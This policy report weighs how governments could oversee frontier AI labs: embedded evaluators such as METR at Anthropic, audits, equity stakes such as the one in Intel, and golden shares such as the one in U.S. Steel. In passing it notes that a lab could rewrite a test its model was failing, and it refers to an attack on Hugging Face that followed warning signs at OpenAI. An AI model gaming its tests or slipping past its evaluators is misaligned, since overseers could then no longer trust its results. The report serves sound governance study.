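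In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with the company that the catastrophic risks from Anthropic's mid-July models were low, but thought those models might already have crossed the company's early warning threshold. Anthropic's safety policy attaches importance to such thresholds, so even a small difference can matter. A lab that sets its own thresholds also decides when it has reached them, but an outsider who has read the private evidence can question that decision.

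METR had already criticized Anthropic in May, when it reviewed the company's February risk report and found that the report did not adequately support its conclusion (METR, 2026). One problem was a staff survey with a small sample and imprecise questions, which METR thought provided little evidence about the overall risk.

The public cannot check most of the reasoning in the November assessment. Anthropic had the right to redact any non-public information, and it removed a majority of the evidence METR had found most informative. METR could say that a redaction affected its findings, but could not fully describe the redacted material. It acknowledged that readers have to rely on its judgment "much more than would be ideal."

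McCandlish accepted that the redactions make METR's work harder to check, but defended them by saying that the details were commercially sensitive and that publishing them "risks handing out a roadmap for others to go faster." This worry is reasonable, since a public recipe for faster research would make racing worse. Withholding the details was also convenient for a company about to go public. Outsiders can't tell how much each motive mattered without seeing the redacted passages.

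A government could read the evidence without publishing it. thezvi wants Congress to see METR's full report of about 100 pages, and supports journalist Kelsey Piper's suggestion that Congress subpoena Anthropic. A committee with cleared staff could then judge whether the redactions protected the public or only the company.

The embedded team works under narrower redaction rules, so its assessments should contain more information, though how much more is hard to predict. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) gives compute and training information as examples of what the company considers too sensitive to share publicly, and both were central to METR's question about speed.

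It is also unclear how much METR's findings changed at Anthropic. In September, while METR was still collecting data, Amodei had already named AI-driven acceleration as his first reason for wanting to slow down. After the report came out, McCandlish promised new steps on safety and security and the company's own analysis of its pace. METR could not have required any of this. It could tell the public that research was speeding up, but Anthropic still decided whether to slow down.

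### Nuclear inspectors and bank examiners

Governments have stationed their own people inside risky companies for decades. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission keeps resident inspectors at American nuclear plants, usually at least two to a site. They have offices there and can go almost anywhere without notice. The commission's rules have long barred plant staff from warning one another that an inspector has arrived. The commission also limits how long an inspector stays at one plant, so that inspectors don't grow too close to the people they watch. Specialists from its regional offices visit to cover subjects the residents don't know well.

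The Federal Reserve and other regulators assign teams of examiners to large banks. The examiners read internal documents, question managers and send the bank a list of problems it must fix. Amodei cites these examiners as the precedent for his plan, but they differ from METR's team in several ways.

| | METR at Anthropic | Resident nuclear inspectors | Bank examiners |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who employs them | A nonprofit | A federal regulator | Federal and state regulators |
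| Why the company lets them in | It agreed to | The law requires it | The law requires it |
| What the public sees | METR's reports, minus redactions | Most safety inspection reports | Very little, because findings are confidential |
| Who can force a change | Nobody outside the company | The regulator, which can fine a plant or shut it down | The regulator, which can fine a bank or restrict its business |

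Inspectors who work on site can still miss serious problems. In 2002, workers at the Davis-Besse nuclear plant in Ohio discovered that leaking acid had eaten a large cavity into the reactor's steel lid. Resident inspectors had worked at the plant while the damage was growing. A Nuclear Regulatory Commission task force later found that the agency's staff had seen some of the signs, such as acid deposits and filters clogged with rust, without understanding what they meant. An evaluator in an AI lab has a harder job, because nobody has decades of experience recognizing failing models.

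The collapse of Silicon Valley Bank in 2023 shows that a problem can go unfixed even when examiners understand it. The Federal Reserve's review of its own supervision, published the following month, found that examiners had underestimated how vulnerable the bank was as it grew, but had noticed several of its weaknesses well before it failed. In 2021, they found serious flaws in how the bank prepared for a sudden loss of deposits. In 2022, they lowered their rating of its management and began work on a memorandum of understanding, an informal enforcement agreement that would commit the bank to fixing its problems. When the bank failed, it had 31 open supervisory findings, about three times as many as similar banks.

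The agreement was still not ready on March 9, 2023, when customers withdrew more than $40 billion in one day. Regulators closed the bank the next day. The review partly blamed the supervisors' habit of gathering more evidence and seeking consensus before taking stronger action. Meanwhile, the bank's managers had made one problem look smaller by changing the assumptions in their interest-rate risk model. A lab could similarly rewrite a test that its new model was about to fail.

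These examiners had legal powers that METR lacks, and they still acted too slowly. Evaluators at AI labs may have even less time to act. At OpenAI, less than two months passed between the first warning signs and the attack on Hugging Face. An embedded evaluator might have seen the same signs and been no better at getting the company's leaders to take them seriously.

A law on embedded evaluators should therefore say what happens after a bad finding. For example, it could require the lab to answer a serious warning within a few days, and to stop using the model internally if a regulator found the answer inadequate. Such a rule would cause some needless interruptions and might make evaluators hesitate to issue warnings. But a warning with no deadline can go unresolved for months, as the bank's did.

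### Too few, too close and too easy to remove

Jacob Krell of the security company Suzu Labs objects that "six people cannot audit a frontier AI lab." He told Global Security Mag that large banks get resident teams, rotating staff and decades of established procedure, while METR's team will struggle just to keep up with the documents. He still prefers the arrangement to nothing, but would treat it as a pilot and wants the team to grow as models become more capable.

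METR's study of research speed suggests he is right about the numbers. One question took two and a half people eleven weeks, with a lot of help from Anthropic's staff. At that rate, six people could work on about two such questions at a time, and Amodei's list of duties for them is much longer. Money may not be the main obstacle to a bigger team, since METR announced in August that it had raised commitments of about $71 million in six months. But people who can evaluate a frontier model are scarce, and the labs want to hire them too.

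In *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, SE Gyges (2026) answers no. METR has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it works from a shared research center that hosts some lab staff. Gyges argues that METR would probably have to withdraw under the standards for financial auditors, because an accountant who had lived with or dated the people under audit would have a conflict of interest.

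Anthropic's own, less strict criteria require that evaluators hold no equity in the company and not depend on it financially or operationally. METR accepts no payment for its risk assessments, according to its *Featured Research*, though labs give it access and free use of their models. It could not do much of its work if they stopped, so it has a reason to stay on good terms with them.

METR has publicly called one Anthropic risk report inadequate and another understated, which is the best evidence that these ties have not silenced it. Friendship could still influence what evaluators choose to investigate or how readily they accept a colleague's explanation, and published reports would not reveal that. Rotating evaluators between labs, as the nuclear regulator rotates inspectors between plants, would help, but it is difficult while so few people can do the work and only one lab has let them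 in.

Gyges also objects that Anthropic can revoke whatever authority METR has. He wrote this a month before the company announced its terms, which still allow it to do so. If Anthropic expelled the team, METR could tell the public, and the company would be embarrassed shortly after promising openness. The risk of embarrassment might protect the evaluators in a minor dispute, but it would be much less reliable if a report threatened a major release or the company's share price, which is when access would matter most.

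In September, Amodei called for governments to require other frontier labs to match Anthropic's commitment, and his November proposals would require all of them to accept embedded evaluators. The objection that labs can revoke access supports such a law, but it gives little reason to refuse a voluntary team in the meantime, provided nobody treats the team's presence as proof that a lab is safe.

Embedding also creates a security risk that the critics mention less, because each person with near-employee access is another person a foreign intelligence service could bribe or hack. METR reported two security incidents of its own in 2026. Attackers stole a key for using public models, and later searched its public-facing systems for weaknesses. METR believes they reached nothing sensitive. A lab working toward SL3 or above would have to screen embedded evaluators and restrict their access to model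 weights just as it does for its own staff.

### If the evaluators worked for the state

CAISI and the UK AI Security Institute, a research body inside the British government, are the obvious American and foreign candidates to supply government evaluators. Both already test models by agreement with the labs, and some of their findings have led to changes. OpenAI wrote in September 2025 that CAISI had found two security flaws in ChatGPT Agent. An attacker could have combined them with another trick to take control of a user's session, and OpenAI fixed them within one business day. Software flaws are an easy case because the company wanted them fixed as much as the testers did.

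Neither body can currently require a lab to host its evaluators. If Congress gave CAISI that power, a lab could no longer remove evaluators whose findings it disliked. Government evaluators with security clearances could compare what they saw with classified intelligence about who was trying to steal the models. If Congress also gave officials the power to act on the findings, evaluators could report directly to them. They could also read everything that Anthropic removed from METR's report, because a trade secret is much safer in a confidential government file than in a public document.

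The public might then learn less. Bank examiners keep their findings confidential partly so that a critical report doesn't start a run on the bank. Depositors at Silicon Valley Bank, for example, did not know about the 31 open findings. The public could at least learn from METR's heavily redacted assessment that Anthropic's research had sped up. A law could require government evaluators to publish their main conclusions, but its exception for secrets would have to be narrow, or officials could classify most of what they found.

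State evaluators are also less independent of politics. CAISI belongs to the Commerce Department, which took two Anthropic models offline in June with a letter that gave no reason. Lab employees might speak less freely to an evaluator whose superiors could do that again. An administration could also use what its evaluators learned to pressure a lab it was in a dispute with, as the Pentagon was with Anthropic in February. Congress could limit this by restricting evaluators to safety questions and controlling which other agencies receive their findings.

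The UK institute is further from American politics, but it has no authority over American companies. The US government might object to a foreign government having near-employee access to a leading lab, since it was reluctant to let the European Commission examine Mythos. British evaluators would probably do better as partners of an American team than as its replacement.

A mixed arrangement may work best. Private evaluators such as METR could do the daily work under a government license, publish what they can, and have a legal duty to give the full evidence to a regulator. Private and government evaluators already work together to some extent, since METR gives technical help to the European AI Office and works with the UK institute. The government would gain information about every lab without hiring all the experts, and the public would still hear from someone outside the government.

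### Required audits

Some states have started with audits, which are less intrusive than a resident team. Illinois law requires outside audits of frontier labs, and California has a registry for AI auditors. An auditor usually compares a company's records with a set of rules and reports whether the company followed them. This is a good way to check, for example, whether a lab ran every test it committed to in its safety framework. But a lab that commits to little, as California's SB 53 allows, could pass the audit with weak safeguards.

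An audit could also miss the kind of thing METR found in November, because no rule covered how quickly Anthropic's research could speed up and an auditor would have had no particular reason to ask. Evaluators who spend months in a lab can follow up when a researcher mentions something odd.

A lab can't cancel an audit that the law requires, but it may still be able to choose the auditor. In its report on the METR arrangement, Reuters noted experts' concern that Anthropic and OpenAI choose their own reviewers. A company that picks and pays its auditor can look for a lenient one. A regulator could prevent this by assigning auditors from a registry. The registry would need enough people who understand frontier models, though, and for now many of them work for the labs or for the few groups that already evaluate these models.

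## What would a government equity stake change?

Owning shares in a lab would give a government part of the profits and perhaps a vote, in addition to the information it can get from evaluators and auditors. The US government has already taken stakes in 41 companies during Trump's second term, without congressional approval, according to a Cato Institute analysis cited in CBS News' *The Trump administration owns stakes in 41 private businesses*. The most valuable stake is in the chipmaker Intel, which had to publish the terms because it is publicly traded. Those terms are the best guide to what a stake in an AI lab might look like.

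### What Intel agreed to

Intel and the Commerce Department signed their deal on August 22, 2025. According to Intel's *Form 8-K* (2025) for that day, the government agreed to pay the company $8.87 billion. The government had already committed all of this money. About $5.7 billion came from a grant Intel had won under the CHIPS Act, a 2022 law that subsidizes American chip factories. The other $3.2 billion was for Secure Enclave, a program under the same act that supports chipmaking for the government.

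In return, Intel agreed to issue up to 433.3 million new shares, or 9.9 percent of the company, at an average price of $20.47. Commerce received 274.6 million of them when the factory money arrived on August 27. Intel put the other 158.7 million in escrow, and Commerce receives them in batches as the government pays for Secure Enclave. If some of that money is still unpaid when the program ends, Commerce gets half of the remaining shares at no charge and Intel cancels the rest.

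The government's stake in Intel gives it very little control. The stake comes without a board seat, as SiliconANGLE's *Trump says US government will take 10% stake in Intel* (2025) reported. The Commerce Department must vote for the board's nominees and proposals, and against anything the board doesn't recommend. It may vote freely only in a few cases, such as a proposal that would break the agreement or badly damage Intel's relationship with the government. Intel's directors therefore gained a very large shareholder that must nearly always support them, and the company warned its other investors that their votes would count for less.

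One term does discourage Intel from selling its foundry, the chip-manufacturing business. Commerce holds a warrant, a right to buy shares later at a fixed price, for 240.5 million more Intel shares at $20 each. It can use the warrant only if Intel's stake in the foundry falls below 51 percent. At Intel's closing price of $62.54 on December 1, 2026, the government would gain about $10 billion on paper by using the warrant, at the other shareholders' expense. Directors who wanted to sell the foundry would have to count that as a cost. The warrant lasts only five years, and it would not deter a sale if the share price fell below $20.

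The government also gave up some of its influence over Intel when it moved from a conditional grant to an equity stake. The original grant paid out as Intel reached project milestones. Intel's *Form 8-K* (2025) for August 27 shows that Commerce dropped the milestones, its right to part of the cash that successful projects earned, and workforce rules that went beyond existing law. It kept some restrictions, including limits on expanding chip production in certain foreign countries.

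### What the stake has done since

The stake has made a lot of money on paper. It was worth $61.7 billion at its peak on June 30, 2026, and $27.1 billion on December 1, according to the Los Angeles Times' *How a thuggish White House and feckless board led Intel to give* (2026), a critical opinion column. Both figures count all 433.3 million shares. But *How Trump Used Chip Funding to Secure a U.S. Stake in Intel* (Kasanmascheff, 2026) reports that Intel released only about 24 million shares from escrow in the nine months to September 26. The shares Commerce controls are therefore probably worth much less than those figures.

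The government's shares have not clearly changed any decision at Intel. Commerce has not used the warrant. The warrant may have discouraged Intel from selling its foundry, but a decision not to sell would leave little evidence, and Intel already planned to build factories before the deal.

The clearest pressure on Intel came before the government owned a stake. On August 7, 2025, Trump demanded that chief executive Lip-Bu Tan resign over his ties to China. Eleven days later, according to court documents described in *‘Rejection will have consequences’* (Stan, 2026), a Commerce Department lawyer told Intel's finance chief not to make the "mistake of thinking that this is a negotiation." The lawyer accepted that the board could refuse, but said he couldn't predict the consequences.

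Intel shareholder Richard Paisner is suing the company's board and the Commerce Department over the deal, which he calls extortion. Intel's lawyers reply that the board did negotiate and won better terms, including immediate release of the grants. A federal judge was due to hear the case on December 10.

The government has also influenced a company in which it had no stake. According to Mint's *'Maybe I should do it'* (2026), Nvidia's board reinstated Jensen Huang as chief executive in November 2026, less than two weeks after letting him go, allegedly under intense White House lobbying. Nvidia said that senior officials had given it confidence that his return posed no national security risk. An administration that can restrict a company's exports and buy its products already has many ways to influence it.

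The Pentagon's deal with the rare-earth mining company MP Materials did bring new money. In July 2025, the Pentagon invested $400 million in stock that it could convert into ordinary shares. The news site SAN reports that this gave it an effective stake of 15 percent, plus a ten-year warrant to buy more. The Pentagon wanted to make the United States less dependent on China for rare earths, and the company could use the money to increase supply. Frontier labs need such an investment less because they can usually raise money elsewhere.

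### The proposals for AI labs

Talks about a stake in OpenAI began before the Intel deal became a model for others. Engadget's *The Trump administration is reportedly in talks about taking a stake* traces them to 2025, when Altman first proposed the idea to the administration. In June 2026, Trump described a "partnership" that would give the public "pieces" of the big AI companies. He said of the American people that it "would make 'em rich" (Hale, 2026, *'It would make 'em rich'*).

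In early July, the Financial Times reported that OpenAI was discussing a 5 percent stake for the government. Altman wanted the other leading American AI companies to contribute the same share, perhaps to a fund modeled on Alaska's, which invests the state's oil wealth and pays residents a yearly dividend. According to The Tech Portal's *OpenAI could offer a 5% stake to the US government* (2026), nobody had said whether the shares would carry votes, whether the government or a separate fund would hold them, or whether the public would receive any money. In late November, press accounts still described the offer only as a proposal from July.

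Senator Bernie Sanders wants a much larger stake. His bill would impose a one-time 50 percent tax, payable in shares, on the stock of AI companies with at least $200 million in annual AI sales. According to his office's *Sanders Introduces Legislation to Create $7 Trillion AI Sovereign Wealth Fund*, a seven-member commission would use the shares' voting power to block harmful decisions and push for better ones.

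The president would choose the commissioners from a list supplied by Congress, and the Senate would confirm them. The bill's summary, *American A.I. Sovereign Wealth Fund Act*, reserves one seat for an expert in AI safety and another for someone who represents public safety. Sanders also promised the government equal representation on each company's board when he announced the plan in *The Public Should Own Half of the Big A.I. Companies*, but the summary doesn't mention board seats.

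The American Action Forum, a think tank that opposes the bill, notes that companies would have to pay with newly issued shares. To give the public half, a company with 100 shares would need to issue another 100 and receive nothing for them, so each existing share would lose about half its value. *Government Ownership Isn't the Answer to AI Anxiety* (Huddleston and DeHaven, 2026) cites the argument that this would violate the Fifth Amendment, which forbids the government to take private property without fair payment. Sanders calls the share transfer a tax, and the courts would have to decide whether it is one.

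Roll Call (2026) judged the bill unlikely to pass a Republican Congress. The bill had not received a committee hearing by July. Democrats made large gains in the November midterms, but Sanders will have to reintroduce it in January, and Trump could veto it.

No public report shows Anthropic taking part in talks about giving the government shares. Hindustan Times' *OpenAI in talks with US govt for 5% stake* says Anthropic has instead suggested a "digital dividend," payments to Americans funded by taxes on AI companies. But Anthropic doesn't seem to object to public ownership in principle, since Sanders's summary quotes an Anthropic proposal for national wealth funds "with stakes in AI."

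Anthropic's stock market listing on November 19 did not bring in the government either. The company placed $26 billion of shares privately alongside the public sale, and Khaleej Times' *Anthropic valued at over $2 trillion in Nasdaq debut* (2026) lists seven technology companies as the buyers. The listing makes a free stake harder to arrange because Anthropic now has public shareholders who would lose part of their holdings and could sue, as Paisner did. But the government could now buy shares on the market if Congress gave it the money. At the first day's close, 5 percent of Anthropic would have cost about $65 billion.

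| | Intel deal | OpenAI's reported offer | Sanders's bill |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public share | 9.9 percent | 5 percent | 50 percent |
| What the company gets | Grants it had already won, with fewer conditions | No payment reported | Nothing |
| Votes | Commerce must usually vote with the board | Undecided | Yes |
| Board seats | None | None reported | Promised by Sanders, missing from the summary |
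| Status in early December 2026 | In force, with a lawsuit pending | No deal announced | Not passed |

### Profits, decisions and political favor

People want the government to own part of a lab for at least three different reasons, and ownership terms that serve one may not serve another at all.

Some people want the public to share in AI labs' profits. Even a nonvoting stake can do this, because its owner gains as the company grows. Shares can also raise more than a tax on profits while a company is valuable but not yet very profitable. Anthropic had an adjusted operating income of $1.6 billion in the first half of 2026, according to WGCU's *Investors scramble for a piece of AI giant Anthropic in blockbuster IPO* (2026). A 50 percent tax on that income would have raised $800 million, far less than the value of a $65 billion stake. But the stake could lose most of its value if investors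 turned out to be too optimistic.

Others want the government to steer what labs do, but a small stake without votes gives it no power to do that. It wouldn't help the government protect model weights, monitor what happens inside a lab, stop a dangerous model or end racing between labs. Even with votes, a 5 percent stake would rarely decide a shareholder vote. Shareholders elect directors and approve mergers, but they don't usually decide when a training run starts or whether a model is safe to release.

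Intel's terms could even make a government stake bad for safety. Suppose some of a lab's investors proposed that it publish its safety test results, and the board objected. Under the same voting rule, the government would normally have to vote against the proposal. A warrant like Intel's might be more useful. It could let the government buy cheap shares if, for example, the lab moved its model weights out of the country. The trigger would have to be easy to verify, so "releases an unsafe model" would be a poor choice.

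Sanders's plan would give the government real influence. He says the American people "must have the ability to slow it down," and a commission with half the votes at every major lab could press them all to slow down together. That would address racing between labs, which a stake in a single lab cannot do. But with only half the votes, the commission could block a proposal but not pass one. If the government also held half the seats on a lab's board, its directors could stop a release only if it needed the board's approval. If managers could release a model unless the board voted to stop them, a tie would let the release go ahead.

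The dividend could also weaken the commission's control over time. The fund would have to pay out 5 percent of its value each year. If the labs paid no dividends, the fund would probably have to sell shares to raise the money, and it would lose votes with every sale.

A company may also offer shares to win political favor. OpenAI's reported offer came soon after it delayed a model's wider release at the government's request, and while it was preparing to sell shares to the public. The Commerce lawyer had urged Intel's board to consider the benefits of "having a friend in this administration." A stake without votes suits this purpose because the company gives up money but no control. This is the most worrying reason for safety, because the favor a lab would most want is gentler treatment of its next model.

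### Would the government go easy on a company it partly owned?

Huddleston and DeHaven, of the Cato Institute, argue that a regulator may hesitate to enforce rules that lower the value of the government's shares, but they offer no data for this.

Suppose the government owns 5 percent of OpenAI, a stake worth $42.6 billion at the company's March 2026 valuation of $852 billion. Government testers find that a new model can help people make a biological weapon, so officials delay its release for several months. If investors then decide that OpenAI is worth a tenth less, the company loses $85.2 billion in value and the government loses $4.26 billion on paper.

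That is a small sum for the federal government, which spends about as much in five hours. It is also much less than the government lost on Intel on October 30, 2026, when a weak sales forecast cut the value of its stake by about $12 billion, according to The Vanguard USA's *Intel stock falls nearly 29%, US stake loses $12 billion* (2026). The government already has a larger financial interest in company profits because it taxes them at 21 percent, and few people think this makes it unfit to regulate business.

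An official who weighed the whole public interest would still delay the model. If the delay removed a 1 percent chance of an attack that did $1 trillion in damage, it would be worth $10 billion to the public, more than twice the paper loss. The delay might also protect the value of the shares, since a disaster caused by the model could hurt OpenAI far more than losing a few months of sales.

But politicians do not always weigh things this way, because a falling share price is easier to see than an attack that a delay prevented. Trump has boasted that the government paid nothing for its Intel shares. According to Eastern Eye's *Why OpenAI wants the US government to own a £31.9 billion stake*, he also said in May that he should have negotiated for more. A president who treats a rising stake as a personal success might not want his officials to lower its value. A stock market listing makes this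 worse, because investors can react to a delay within minutes.

The conflict grows with the stake. If the government owned half of OpenAI, the same delay would cost it $42.6 billion. Sanders's fund would hold shares in all the large AI companies, worth an estimated $7 trillion, and would pay out about $1,000 a year per American. If stricter rules cut the industry's value by a tenth, each payment would shrink by about $100. Voters would notice, and labs could remind them whenever Congress considered a new safety law.

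A stake in only one lab creates another problem, because the government would gain when that lab's competitors ran into trouble. If the government had owned part of OpenAI when it restricted Anthropic's models in June 2026, many people would have suspected it of protecting its investment. Equal stakes in every lab, as Altman suggests, would remove the motive to favor one over another, but the government would still have a reason to protect the established labs from newcomers.

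These roles already overlap in the Commerce Department. It holds the Intel shares, controls chip exports, and houses CAISI. If it also held OpenAI shares, the same department would examine a model, decide whether to restrict it, and profit from its success. The government also collects an estimated 15 to 20 percent of the proceeds when it approves certain sales of AI chips to China, so it earns money from exports that it restricts for security reasons. This doesn't prove that money has influenced any license decision, but outsiders can't easily rule it out.

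Government testers would also know things that other investors don't. Someone at CAISI might learn in March that a model had failed a safety test, while investors didn't find out until May. If the government sold shares in between, the buyers would have good reason to feel cheated. Trump raised a similar concern about a stake in Nvidia, saying in November that he would have "loved" to own part of the company but was worried about legal problems, including possible charges of insider trading.

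### Keeping the shares away from the regulator

An independent fund could reduce most of these conflicts. Congress could put the shares under professional managers who had no contact with the officials who test and regulate models. The fund could hold the same percentage of every large lab, as Altman proposes, and give up its voting rights, as Kalash suggested for a smaller public stake. It could buy and sell only on dates published in advance, so nobody could trade on a secret test result. Alaska's fund shows that a state can manage shared wealth on a large scale. It has more than $89 billion in assets and paid every Alaskan $1,000 in 2025.

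Washington has nothing like this for the shares it already owns. Jonathan Hillman of the Council on Foreign Relations says the government has "many dealmakers and no chief investment officer," according to Mint's *See the Trump administration stock portfolio that spans more than 40 companies*. Creating a fund for AI shares would probably take an act of Congress. The administration defends its authority over the Intel stake by citing the CHIPS Act, which contains no provision for collecting shares from AI labs.

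The commission in Sanders's bill would lack this independence, because its members would have to promote public safety, worker welfare, competition and the environment while also keeping the fund solvent and paying the dividend. If they voted to delay a model, they would shrink the fund. Congress could have one body manage the money and another cast the votes, but the second would look much like a regulator.

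Even a well-designed fund could not prevent every conflict of interest. The president would still know what the shares were worth, and so would voters who received a dividend. A tax like the one Anthropic suggested would avoid public ownership, though it would raise little until the labs earned much larger profits. Congress could also forbid officials to consider the value of public shareholdings when they approve or delay a model, and require them to publish their reasons for courts and journalists to check.

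The more completely a fund is separated from government decisions, the less the government can use it to make a lab safer. The government would need a regulator with legal powers, or a golden share, to stop a model.

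## What could a golden share block?

A golden share gives a government a veto over a list of company decisions but no part of the profits. The company creates one special share, writes the list into its charter and issues the share to the government. The company then needs the government's written consent for anything on the list. Axios' *OpenAI courts Trump administration as its latest investor* (2026) describes an ordinary stake as giving the government a "vested interest" in release decisions. A government that held only a veto would avoid that interest.

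### The share in U.S. Steel

The U.S. government got its first golden share in June 2025, when Japan's Nippon Steel bought U.S. Steel. President Biden had blocked the purchase. President Trump ordered a new review and then allowed the purchase on conditions that included the share. According to a memo by the law firm Cravath, it is a single share of "Class G" stock that brings no economic benefit and that the government can't sell or transfer.

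The full agreement is confidential, but Techdirt's *Corporate Deal Making Made Easy* reprints the part of the company's charter that lists the vetoes. Among other things, U.S. Steel needs consent to:

- change its name, or move its headquarters out of Pittsburgh
- reduce or delay the investments promised in the deal
- close, idle or sell its plant in Granite City, Illinois, before June 18, 2027, or its other production sites before June 18, 2035, except for temporary idling or in emergencies
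- make a significant purchase of an American competitor
- sell steel, on average over six months, for less than 85 percent of a published market price
- cut employees' base pay before June 18, 2030

Under the charter, anything the company does on this list without consent is legally void.

The charter mentions Trump by name, and while he is president the company needs his consent or that of someone he designates. At other times, it needs consent from the Treasury and Commerce departments, S&P Global reports. Techdirt objects that a real security measure would go through agencies whoever was president. That seems right, and using agencies would matter more at an AI lab, where the person giving consent would need technical advice as well as authority.

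The share also lets the president choose one director. Trump gave that seat to David Shapiro, a Commerce Department lawyer (*Letter From the President to United States Steel Corporation*, 2025).

The government got all this through Section 721 of the Defense Production Act, which allows it to review foreign purchases of American companies and impose conditions. *White House Secures Corporate Governance Interest in the United States Steel Corporation*, an article in the Harvard Law Review, argues that a court challenge would probably fail, because judges are not allowed to review the president's finding that a purchase threatens national security. But the conditions must address the danger from that purchase. No foreign buyer is acquiring OpenAI or Anthropic, so to get similar control over either lab, the government would probably need the lab's agreement or a new law.

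### Did Trump use the share at Granite City?

In September 2025, U.S. Steel told nearly 800 workers at its Granite City plant that production would stop in November but that they would still be paid. The company dropped the plan about two weeks later. Paoli (2025), in *Trump is already wielding his ‘golden share’ authority at U.S. Steel*, relayed a Wall Street Journal report that Trump had used the golden share to block the plan.

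The people involved have since given different accounts. The White House said it had blocked the decision "with the threat of the president invoking his golden share authority," according to Transport Topics. In CBS News' *CEO David Burritt says U.S. Steel "absolutely" still an American company*, U.S. Steel's chief executive denied that Trump had vetoed anything. Burritt also said in April 2026 that the share had not changed the company's strategy, according to Semafor's *US Steel CEO says Nippon deal is paying off* (2026). In June, a reporter asked Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick whether the government had used the share or influenced decisions indirectly. He answered "a little bit" but indicated that formal use had not been necessary, according to CBS News' *Howard Lutnick, commerce secretary, talks U.S. Steel and "golden share"*.

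The most likely explanation is that the threat was enough. If so, the share works mostly through phone calls, which leave no public record of what officials asked for. It is also unclear how much of the pressure came from the share. Burritt has called Trump's steel tariffs a "game changer," and a company that profits from tariffs has other reasons to please the president who sets them.

The cost of keeping the plant open is just as uncertain. In December, U.S. Steel announced that it was restarting a furnace there because customers wanted more steel (*U. S. Steel to Restart Granite City’s Blast Furnace B*, 2025). The government may have saved the company from a mistake, or demand may have happened to recover.

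### British vetoes and the European court

Starting in the 1980s, the British government kept golden shares in many of the companies it privatized, mainly to stop unwanted takeovers. Its golden share in BAE Systems, a defense company, prevents any foreign investor from holding more than 15 percent of the votes and requires a British chief executive, but it doesn't cover prices or wages.

British ministers often chose not to use these powers. In 1988 they let BP take over the oil company Britoil after BP gave assurances about the business. The next year they gave up their golden share in the carmaker Jaguar early, which cleared the way for Ford to buy it. A golden share therefore doesn't guarantee that a lab will stay independent, because the government can agree to a sale.

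The European Court of Justice ruled against several golden shares in 2002 and 2003. One was Britain's share in BAA, the owner of Heathrow. It let the government veto the sale of certain airports and came with a 15 percent limit on any shareholder's votes. The court held that such powers discouraged investors from other member states and so restricted the free movement of capital. Britain kept its golden shares in defense companies because EU law has an exception for essential security interests.

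The court did accept a Belgian arrangement for gas pipelines and related assets. The minister could oppose only specific decisions, had to act within a strict time limit, and had to give reasons that a court could review. American law has no equivalent rule on the free movement of capital, and the consent clause in U.S. Steel's charter includes no deadline or requirement to give reasons. Still, the Belgian limits would suit an AI lab well. They would have helped in June 2026, when the Commerce Department took two Anthropic models offline without explanation.

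### One percent of a Chinese platform

Chinese state bodies use a different kind of special share. They buy about 1 percent of a technology company's Chinese subsidiary and get a board seat. In 2021, a state-backed investor bought 1 percent of a ByteDance unit that held licenses for Douyin, the Chinese version of TikTok, and named one of its three directors. A similar holding in a unit of Weibo, a social media platform, came with a director who could veto some decisions about content. According to Techdirt, TikTok says the ByteDance holding affects only the Douyin business.

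These stakes carry only a trivial claim on profits. The government's influence comes from its director, who can object while a policy is still a draft, without waiting for a formal request for consent. How much this adds in China is unclear, because regulators there can already revoke a platform's license or order it to remove content. The shares at least show that a government can gain a say over speech while owning very little of a company.

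### Would a lab stagnate?

R Street argues that state ownership of technology companies reliably leads to stagnation and cronyism, even when the stake is small. It gives three European examples. Deutsche Telekom, partly owned by the German state, lobbied to protect its old copper network while Germany fell behind in broadband. At Airbus, French and German leaders bargained over whose workers would lose their jobs after the A380 airliner ran more than two years late. In 2015, the French government spent about $1.3 billion on extra Renault shares to defeat a proposal to keep one vote per share.

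R Street calls such stakes golden shares, but in all three cases the governments were ordinary shareholders with large investments. France won at Renault by buying more votes, which the holder of a single veto share can't do. So the examples are weak evidence about a government that can veto a few listed decisions and has no profits to protect. R Street also concedes that Airbus succeeded in challenging Boeing.

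The golden-share cases offer less support for R Street's prediction of stagnation. Rolls-Royce has had a golden share since 1987 and still makes some of the world's leading aircraft engines. ByteDance has kept growing since 2021. U.S. Steel's new owner is investing heavily, although one year is too short to judge the effect of a rule against closing plants.

The objection is stronger on political interference. The vetoes over U.S. Steel's prices, pay and plants reach well into ordinary management, and its chief executive has to stay on good terms with the officials who can refuse him. R Street asks whether a government with similar power over a lab would use it to shape what the models tell people. The Weibo director's powers make that worry reasonable. An official who disliked a chatbot's answers about the president could delay consent to its next release without giving a reason, leaving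 the company to guess it.

Lutnick replies that the government keeps its "noses in, fingers out." A veto does differ from management, because its holder can't choose the products, hire the staff or set the budget. The Harvard Law Review article adds that a veto is more flexible than a fixed rule, since the company can try to persuade the government not to use it. But those talks also give officials a chance to ask for something in return. They would have much less to bargain with if the veto covered only a short list of decisions and they had to meet deadlines and give reasons, as in Belgium.

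### A list for a frontier lab

Kim's *Why we need a TVA for AI* mentions proposals for golden shares in AI companies that would let governments step in when public safety is threatened. Under that wording, the lab and the government could disagree about what counts as a threat every time the government tried to step in. It would be better to name in advance the decisions the government can block, as U.S. Steel's charter does.

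However, a lab's board or shareholders vote on only some of the decisions that matter for safety. The table shows who would typically make each decision, though labs differ.

| Decision that needs consent | Who would typically make it | Would a board-level veto catch it in time? |
|---|---|---|
| Selling control of the lab | Directors and shareholders | Yes |
| Moving model weights abroad | Directors for a large data center, staff for a copied file | Only for the data center |
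| Dissolving the safety committee | Directors | Yes, but they could weaken it instead |
| Training a model above a stated capability | Executives and research leaders | Probably not |
| Releasing such a model | Executives, perhaps with a board committee | Only if the launch has to wait for consent |

**A sale of control** is the easiest decision to block. A merger takes months, needs formal votes and has no effect until someone files the papers, so a clause that voids unapproved sales is effective. The list of decisions that need the state's consent would still have to cover deals that achieve the same result without a sale. In 2024, Microsoft hired most of the staff of the AI startup Inflection and paid to license its models, but did not buy the company.

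A government could use a golden share to veto a planned data center abroad, for example in the Persian Gulf, because the lab would negotiate the contract long before any model weights arrived. The veto would not stop an engineer from copying the weights to a foreign server. A court could declare that transfer void, but the copy would still be there. Preventing it would require technical limits on who can export the files.

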